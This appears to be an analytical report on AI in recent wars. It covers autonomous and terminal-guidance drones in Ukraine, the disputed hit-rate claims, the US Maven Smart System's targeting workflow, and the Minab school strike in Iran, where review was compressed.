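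Pilots, manufacturers and outside researchers have described regular combat use of terminal guidance. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) writes that it spread on a large scale among short-range FPVs in 2025 and among longer-range drones in 2026. It is less clear how common it has become. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and built nearly two million drones of all kinds that year. The Kyiv Independent calls AI fairly standard on FPVs, but Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, thinks drones with autonomous functions are still a small percentage of those used. She adds, in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), that there are no reliable estimates.

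The best physical evidence of drones that choose their own targets comes from Russia's V2U. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2U drones found a small Nvidia computer for running AI software, and the examples recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment that an operator would need to pick targets during the flight. But the wreckage does not show whether a particular drone was searching freely or heading for a preprogrammed location.

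The evidence for Ukrainian drones of this kind consists mainly of claims. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets without any radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strike and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, claims that ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" attacked Russian troops near Chasiv Yar in 2024. The drones sent back no video, but according to Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy's company later sent piloted drones to the area, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. McAuliffe also mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so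 it is unclear whether they selected any targets themselves.

Even a well-known strike can be hard to classify. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that debris analysis showed the drone had chosen its own target. According to McAuliffe, operators chose the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point. The two accounts may use "target" in different senses. If McAuliffe is right, the software explains very little about the deaths, because people had already decided to attack the petrol station.

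The Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a range of more than 200 km, matters more because Ukraine uses so many of them. A defence source told Janes, a defence publisher, that Ukraine had used over 10,000 in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds towards a rough target area and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

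That sounds like autonomous search, but Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that the Hornet communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. Steep dives can break that connection, and the drone then uses its target lock to finish the attack. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that he also said every system now on the battlefield has a human in the loop to a large extent. Brown and Zhluktenko could both be right if the software finds possible targets and an operator confirms one before the dive, but neither account establishes that this always happens.

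### What the hit rates measure

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which says autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are estimates from interviews, not from a trial or mission logs. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, which makes the figures somewhat more credible. However, some of those interviewees sell the systems, and they may all have been repeating the same estimate.

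The gain also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPVs typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. A 75% success rate is five times a 15% rate but less than double a 40% rate. If units gave the first modules to their best pilots, part of the apparent gain would come from the pilots' skill.

CSIS adds that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. This largely restates the claim about hit rates, because the average number of drones per hit is one divided by the hit rate. A 12% rate means about eight drones per hit, and a 75% rate means about 1.3.

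It is also unclear what counts as a success. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. Lipa's drone hit the warehouse but may have hurt nobody. The denominator matters just as much. If a unit launches 100 drones, of which 60 get close enough to lock on and 48 hit, the hit rate is 80% of locks but 48% of launches. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to quote the higher figure.

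Manufacturers have supplied most of the other figures. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80% with his products, though he called the results preliminary. RBC-Ukraine, relaying Le Monde, reported that all of the first ten test launches with the company's TFL-1 module hit their targets. Ten launches are a very small sample, since a module with a true hit rate of 75% would hit ten out of ten about once in 18 such tests, and a test does not reproduce everything an enemy may do. According to EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal*, The Fourth Law and its partner Ukrainian Armor say that TFL-1 makes strikes with their UB60D drone two to four times more effective.

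More recent figures have not settled the matter. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still cited the CSIS rates from the year before. The figure of 10,000 Hornets is a count of drones used and does not include a hit rate. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a new figure in a 2026 article published by Air Force Times. He said automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, but this seems to describe how often software can detect a target. A drone that hits 80% of the targets a pilot has chosen could do much worse if it had to find them itself.

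Pilots disagree about how well terminal guidance works. One in the 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was still "raw" and struggled with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. The makers of VGI-9 claim it can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. Another pilot, with the call sign Mex, said he could not have hit what was probably a Russian tank about 20 km away without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which cites a Reuters story.

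Terminal guidance very plausibly raises the hit rate, because it removes a known cause of failure. The size of the increase, whether twofold or fivefold, is much less certain. Bondar herself told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing is behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. A unit could estimate the increase better, and fairly cheaply, by fitting modules to a random half of its drones and counting every launch.

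### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

A pilot can also avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, as it flies. The fibre carries the commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot has a clear picture and can still turn the drone away at the last moment.

Russia first used fiber-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian forces who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply route. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* says the drones contributed to Ukraine losing 25% more vehicles than Russia there. Ukraine then built its own. By September 2026, they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

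A fibre-optic drone has to carry its own cable, which limits its range and payload, as dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains. A longer cable weighs more and leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. Claimed ranges have still grown. The Atlantic Council mentions a Ukrainian model that reaches about 40 km, and Fedorov said that Russia began using drones with a range of up to 50 km in late 2025, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company now sells 100 km reels in Russia, but this does not prove that a small drone can carry such a reel that far with a useful warhead.

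The cable also restricts the drone's movement, because it may snag on trees or buildings if the drone circles or doubles back. Defenders can cut the fibre, shoot at the drone, put up smoke or hang nets over roads. Russian crews sometimes use one drone to make a hole in a net and send a second through it, according to 24 Канал's *Вони дуже маленькі*.

The price of good fibre has also risen, from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, partly because data centres need it too. The head of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries said that the cable for one drone with a 30 km range can cost nearly $1,000. Some makers are therefore switching to radio control or to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which relays the Financial Times. At the 2025 price, $1,000 would have bought at least ten of The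 Fourth Law's modules.

Fibre-optic cable weakens the argument that jamming makes autonomy necessary. At ranges of 30 or 40 km, an operator can use cable to keep control of the final approach despite jamming, and the National Guard's heavy use of cable suggests that units find this practical. At 200 km, cable is not a realistic option for a drone like the Hornet. An army attacking at that range can rely on a satellite link that may fail in the dive or add terminal guidance to cover that failure. Otherwise, it has to forgo the attack.

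Russia uses both methods on the same type of aircraft. In November 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president said that Russian forces were flying more Molniyas by cable, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). A pilot flying by cable can still call off an attack, though the cable does not ensure that they will.

### After the lock

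If the link drops after the lock, nobody can recall the drone. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses contact 500 metres from its target flies without human control for 20 seconds. CSIS puts the average range of target recognition in combat at 1 km, and at up to 2 km in good conditions. At the same speed, a drone that lost contact at those distances would fly without human control for 40 to 80 seconds. Locking on earlier therefore gives more protection against jamming but can also lengthen the time in which nobody can intervene.

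A civilian may walk into the scene in the seconds after the drone loses its link. A second drone may be filming, so the pilot could see this but be unable to intervene. In the earlier test for review, the share of errors the reviewer catches falls to zero once the link is gone, so the reviewer has to catch any error before then.

Terminal guidance can reasonably be defended on the grounds that an artillery shell cannot be recalled either, and is likely to be less precise than a drone homing in on one chosen vehicle. But the drone follows its target, while an ordinary shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it. A vehicle at 60 km/h travels about 330 metres in 20 seconds, possibly from an empty road into a village, so the pilot approves an attack on the vehicle without knowing where the drone will hit it.

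The pilot also sees the target best in the last seconds. Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks, and many FPVs have cheap analogue cameras. At 50 metres, a pilot with a cable may recognise that what looked like a military vehicle at 500 metres is a decoy or a civilian car, but a pilot who loses the link at 500 metres has to rely on that first impression. CSIS says that AI can detect decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the things that confuse recognition software.

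The tracker may also lose its target behind trees or in shadow. Newer software tries to find the target again but may pick up something else. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. In one test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a D4 attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators chose not to intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the practice target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

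Investigators of such an error may find few records. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, making it difficult to establish who was responsible and easier to deny a violation. Ukrainian companies encrypt their on-board software so that Russia cannot copy it, and the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Both precautions are sensible against an enemy but could also hinder an investigation. With terminal guidance, a unit could at least save the video up to the moment the link failed, which would show what the pilot knew when locking on.

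### What developers and commanders say

Ukrainian developers mostly reply that a person has made the decision before the drone takes over. Matviyuk said that, to protect civilians, the operator always orders the strike. DroneXL (2026) reports that a human picks every target at the first level of autonomy. It adds that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for deep strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, has said that AI is used almost everywhere but can make mistakes.

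This is a good answer for a tank in an open field 500 metres away, where little is likely to change in 20 seconds, but a weaker one for a moving car near houses.

Some developers want full autonomy. Azhnyuk hopes it could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", which is attractive to a country with about a third of Russia's manpower, but he accepts that large-scale use is nowhere in sight. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone company Sine Engineering, says his company is not pursuing full autonomy. He points out that Tesla has spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving without making a product that people can be sure of.

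Sources differ on what Ukraine's own rules allow. McAuliffe says the Ministry of Defence requires humans to verify targets in the "final stages of interception", while according to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage. If the prohibition is that broad, AI-based terminal guidance would seem to break it routinely. Even under McAuliffe's version, a pilot who loses the link can comply only if confirming the target at lock-on counts as verification in the final stages.

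An analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says Russian drones can increasingly pursue a target after an operator has set it. When Russian officials discuss human control in arms-control talks, they emphasise being able to alter or deactivate a system and to limit the types of target it can attack, but do not insist that a person verify each target, according to McAuliffe's summary of their position. Nobody can alter or deactivate a V2U drone in flight if it has no radio, so the only human control left is whatever limits its operators set before launch.

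## The Maven Smart System: how software shortened targeting

Military staffs work through lists of hundreds of buildings, launchers and radars, whereas Patriot crews and drone pilots deal with one object at a time. The staffs spend much of their time finding targets and agreeing what to do about them. The US military now does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and passes orders to the units that fire. It is a decision-support system with a human in the loop for each strike.

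The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, which analysts were watching for up to 16 hours a day. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the wider Maven programme, which includes the image-recognition models, from the Smart System, where officers see the results and act on them. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that Cukor wanted everything on one digital map, an idea that was controversial within his own team.

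### From a satellite image to a fire order

In the "find" step, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like military equipment. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, writes in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that the detections appear on the whole staff's screens at once, that analysts accept or reject them, and that developers use those answers to improve the models.

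An intelligence officer and the analysts then check each remaining detection against guidance the commander has already approved. The guidance lists the most valuable kinds of target, the standards a target must meet and how to attack each kind. Like pre-authorisation, this moves some of the judgement earlier, but someone still has to approve each strike. The map also outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter article summarising Bloomberg's reporting. These outlines depend on a database, so a hospital that nobody has entered gets no outline, however good the computer vision is.

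Targets that pass these checks go to the software's Target Workbench, where staff prioritise them. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or artillery units that could strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that the algorithm also considers which munition suits the target. A person chooses from the list, and the software routes the request to whoever has authority to approve it. The approved order goes straight to the artillery's control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Staff can then watch the strike on the sensor feeds and store their damage assessments in the same system.

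People click to accept a detection, validate the target, choose the weapon and approve the strike. The unit has some control over how many different people do this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that users of such systems can redesign the workflow, for example to run steps in parallel. A headquarters could therefore reduce the number of reviewers without changing the AI. The reviewers also share one map, which makes their checks less independent. Two people who each catch half of all errors independently will together catch 75%, but only 50% if they rely on the same misleading picture and miss the same errors.

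### Where the language models sit

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. According to CSIS, officers can use language models to question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action. Other tools analyse uploaded documents or help decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies. Officials say Maven now processes about six million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

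Most of this happens before anyone approves a strike, but it can affect the approval. An analyst can check a yellow box against the image underneath in seconds. A summary of thousands of detections is much harder to check because the analyst would have to repeat much of the work, and the whole battle plans that newer agents draft are even harder.

### From Fort Bragg to Iran

The XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, first experimented with the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk (2024), described the series as initially just a way to find targets with AI and pass them digitally to a shooter. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Army Times' *This system may allow small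 Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported at least ten rounds.

In January 2023 the corps and Central Command used the system together from separate locations. The software detected training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada. Staff sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and a B-52 bombed a target in North Carolina. Staff also showed that they could complete the approval process for sensitive targets within two hours.

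Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reports that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

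Training lagged behind the system's use. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a week of instruction for trainers that ended on 27 February 2026, when senior instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators. The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February.

### Twenty people and two thousand

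The best-known claim about Maven, that 20 people did the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to one development exercise. It compares the corps's targeting cell with the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell widely considered the most efficient in US military history. The corps matched the 2003 cell's performance with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000.

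This comparison is between a war and a series of exercises with practice targets. The passage gives no timings, target counts or error rates, so it is unclear what "performance" covers. The two headcounts may also cover different kinds of staff. If the 2,000 included everyone who supplied the 2003 cell with information, a fair count for Maven would include staff from the agency that builds its image models and some from the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. Satellites and networks also improved over those two decades and should get some of the credit.

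Even if the headcounts are right, a hundredfold cut in staff does not mean a hundredfold gain in speed. A cell that handles the same number of targets in the same time with 1% of the people has raised output per person a hundredfold but has not shortened the time from sensing to acting. The claim has also become stronger with repetition, and in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) the 20 people "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell.

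The headcount alone does not show what kind of work disappeared. Some of the 1,980 people no longer involved presumably copied data between systems, and losing that work is no cause for regret. Others may have known a district well enough to notice that a building had changed use.

### Days, minutes and seconds

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also made two direct claims about speed to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The claims cover quite different things.

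| Claimed change | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Days to minutes | Chabrier-Montijo, for the Field Artillery Association | The life cycle of a target in the XVIII Airborne Corps |
| Hours to minutes | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | One targeting cell in one exercise, from sensing to engagement |
| Weeks to hours | Stanley | Synchronising targeting across Central Command's region |
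| Days to seconds | Stanley | "Targeting timelines" in the Iran campaign |
| Tenfold, then a further fivefold | An anonymous official in Manson's book, cited by CSIS | Computer vision, then language models |

Whitworth's account is the most useful because he names a start and an end point, though he gives no exact times and the result comes from a single exercise. "Days to seconds" could be true of one step, such as sending an order, but not of the whole interval for a typical air strike, since the aircraft or missile alone usually needs minutes to arrive.

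Manson's 2024 report for Bloomberg gives a more modest figure that is more informative about human review. One targeting officer estimated signing off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, a gain of about 2.7-fold. At those rates, the time for each target falls from 2 minutes to 45 seconds. The higher rate is one person's estimate of a maximum.

Whether Maven weakened the review depends on how the officer used to spend the other 75 seconds. The review did not suffer if that time went on finding files and copying coordinates, but it got worse if the officer had used the time to take a second look at the image. The estimate does not separate these two uses, although a unit could do so by recording what its officers do on screen.

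Army leaders want to increase the pace to 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Twenty people working only on these decisions would have 72 seconds for each. If only five of them had the authority to decide, those five would have 18 seconds for each. The corps has practised for this by flooding its analysts with thousands of detections, and Chabrier-Montijo says researchers used the results to improve the models. He does not say how many false detections the analysts accepted. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the process behind commanders' final decisions moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

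### How often the software is right

In tests that Bloomberg reported, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's analysts. The training data emphasised deserts, and the success rate fell in other terrain. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, until the developers adjusted it.

These results are more than two years old, and developers have since revised the models many times. CSIS says that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", and Stanley told Congress that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst alone. Neither gives a test result, so there is no public figure to replace the outdated 60%.

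A system that is right 60% of the time can still be very useful. Suppose an area contains 1,000 military vehicles and analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the images. They would find about 84 vehicles, while software that searched every image would find 600. The software would still miss 400, and an analyst who checks only its yellow boxes would not find them. The 60% figure also leaves out false alarms, and a reviewer with 45 seconds needs to know how many of the boxes are wrong.

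Recognising an object is only part of identifying a target. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was treating it as a threat, which a test of object recognition would not have caught.

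Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Airwars figures relayed in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) show 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. In that period the United States also loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified. The figures count against the claim that AI made the campaign safer for civilians, but they cannot show that Maven caused the increase.

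### Thirteen thousand targets

Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in Iran, and later said this took 38 days, an average of about 342 a day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Terrill, more than 2,000 in the first 96. If the actual totals were close to those round numbers, the daily rate fell by about two-thirds after the first day. This would fit an opening attack on targets that planners had prepared before the war.

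CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. TechYes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson* calls it nearly double the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. The first comparison implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, and the second implies that US forces struck over 500 targets in the 2003 opening attack. CSIS does not explain its baseline, while TechYes at least uses a known event.

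The software could apparently have produced far more targets than US forces struck. Manson's figures are 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, while Sandboxx gives up to 1,000 an hour. Even 1,000 a day is about three times the average number struck per day in the campaign. Something other than the software must have limited the strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or a decision to hold back. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units using Maven will run out of ammunition quickly unless the Army also speeds up resupply, which still depends on stock reports that are often inaccurate. Stanley himself asked at a conference in September whether US supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years.

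He told Congress that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works, and cited the number of targets, the growth in users and data, and the shorter timelines as evidence. These figures don't show how much the strikes damaged Iran's forces. Assessing that would require knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were still in use, how many the strikes disabled, and how far Iran's ability to launch missiles fell as a result. Faster targeting may well have helped, particularly against mobile launchers that would otherwise have moved. It may also have led staff to select targets further down the list that had little military value. The total would also include any strike on the wrong building, so the destruction of a school in Minab on the first day matters to any judgement of the campaign.

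### What happens if the map goes dark

An opponent can attack the computers and links that Maven depends on. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He did not say whether the strikes affected Maven, but he asked Congress to support a network of government computing centres, including portable ones that can work without an outside connection. His office had already begun installing Maven-linked computers with forward units. Chabrier-Montijo says the corps's version runs on a low-bandwidth tactical network, which also helps when links are poor.

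A local copy keeps working after the link fails, but it may still show a target that headquarters has since removed.

Because Maven draws on 179 sources, it can lose several and still produce a useful map, and analysts can compare one sensor with another. False data is a different problem, because a convincing decoy or a corrupted database entry can now reach every user at once on the screen they all rely on.

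The Pentagon also depended on a single company, Anthropic, for Maven's language models, and a contract dispute in 2026 forced it to look for others. Allies worry about depending on the United States. NATO's military headquarters uses Maven, but Germany and France have so far declined it for their own forces. According to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026), a Palantir executive insisted in October 2026 that there are "no kill switches" that would let the company or Washington turn it off.

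The smaller staff makes all these failures harder to cope with. If Maven goes down and 20 people have to work by hand at the 2003 rate per person, they will handle about 1% as many targets as the old cell did. To keep working when the software fails, a headquarters needs more people than it uses on a normal day, and they need regular practice in working by hand.

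## The Minab school strike: what compressed review missed

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Classes were in session, and the attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had the building on its target list as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had been a school for years.

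Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published the fullest version, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, in September 2026. Some of the officials took part in the inquiry and should know what it found, but they said they were limited in what they could share. The details of the planning, the staffing cuts and the use of Maven depend almost entirely on the officials' accounts.

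### How many people died, and how many missiles hit

Estimates of the death toll range from about 156 to 175. Local authorities reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children (KBC, *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The investigative outlet Drop Site News gave the same totals and counted 26 teachers among the dead (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission of three independent experts confirmed 157 deaths, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger (Al-Ahed News, *UN Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ for US War Crimes in Iran*). Al-Ahed is close to Hezbollah and therefore partisan, but its figure is consistent with others. The mission counted at least 178 dead in Minab and a second strike that day on the town of Lamerd combined (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission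 says*, 2026). Local authorities put the dead in Lamerd at 21 or more, which would leave about 157 for Minab.

Death tolls given in March were higher. In OHCHR's *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026), Türk, the UN human rights chief, cited a reported 168 deaths. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, told the same UN debate that at least 175 people had died. There was still no final count in September, according to an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

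Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds. An Associated Press investigation found only that at least one US missile had hit the school. Survivors described two hits. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile aimed at the Guard's naval complex next door. If so, the missiles worked as planned and the error was in choosing the target.

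### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the naval complex. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were complete by about 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground.

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main database staff use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry.

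In the earlier test for review, c was the share of errors a reviewer catches. The 2019 analyst noticed that something had changed, but an error counts as caught only if the correction reaches the people who choose the targets. A headquarters with careful analysts could therefore still have a very low c.

The New York Times reported that staff had used satellite images about seven years old, and The Free Press Journal, which retells the Bloomberg investigation, adds that the school did not appear in them. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the site's history, because images from about 2019 should show walls built by 2017 and a playground visible in 2018. Either the images were older than reported, or they did show the changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer images would have solved the problem if the old ones were out of date, but perhaps not if staff had failed to recognise the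 school. Staff also had easier ways to check, such as Iranian business listings, where Reuters found the school.

Accounts differ on what planners believed. The UN mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials cited by Bloomberg instead described an old classification that nobody had updated. Both could be true, since intelligence about a commander at the naval complex might have seemed to confirm the old label. But if there was such intelligence, the database alone does not explain the strike.

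### The last days of February

In the final days before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Officials told Bloomberg that the order meant hitting more than 1,000 targets on the first day and left less time to finalise them. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

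In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. The work includes judging how well each target serves the operation's aims, so the figure does not show that anyone spent only minutes verifying that the Minab site was military.

Other reviewers should have looked at the site too. Albergotti (2026) described the usual practice for such fixed targets in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. People check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources, mostly unnamed, did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison in Minab.

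Commanders can also use an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

### The civilian-harm team

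In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. The Biden administration then built up teams of specialists in civilian-harm mitigation. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and work out less dangerous ways to strike.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team fell from ten to one. No specialist from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was not mandatory, though it had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

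To illustrate the effect of the cuts with invented numbers, suppose the specialists had ten days, working ten hours a day, to examine 1,000 targets before the war. Ten people would have an hour for each target, while one person would have six minutes. Six minutes is still enough to look a building up on a public map, so even the one remaining specialist might have found the school. Leaving the team out may therefore have mattered as much as cutting its staff.

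### Old data, too much trust or too little time

Albergotti's sources blamed ordinary human error, in which analysts misread the images, missed public information or failed to enter it in the right database. He argues that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, because software can take in far more information and even an internet search could have found the school. AI might have found it if someone had set it to look, but the software Central Command was using carried the wrong label through to the final list. Old data was almost certainly necessary for the error, unless the report of a commander at the site turns out to be the real reason for the strike. But old data does not explain why nobody caught the mistake in February 2026, when staff were about to start a war and had good reason to check again.

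The officials Bloomberg cited partly blamed overreliance on software. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target, though the officials could not explain why. Someone who thinks the software has already checked the age of the data may well check it less carefully, which would be a form of automation bias. However, the officials did not identify anyone who had skipped a check for this reason. Investigators did find that staff were highly confident that the site belonged to the Guard, but staff could have got that confidence from the database whether or not they trusted Maven.

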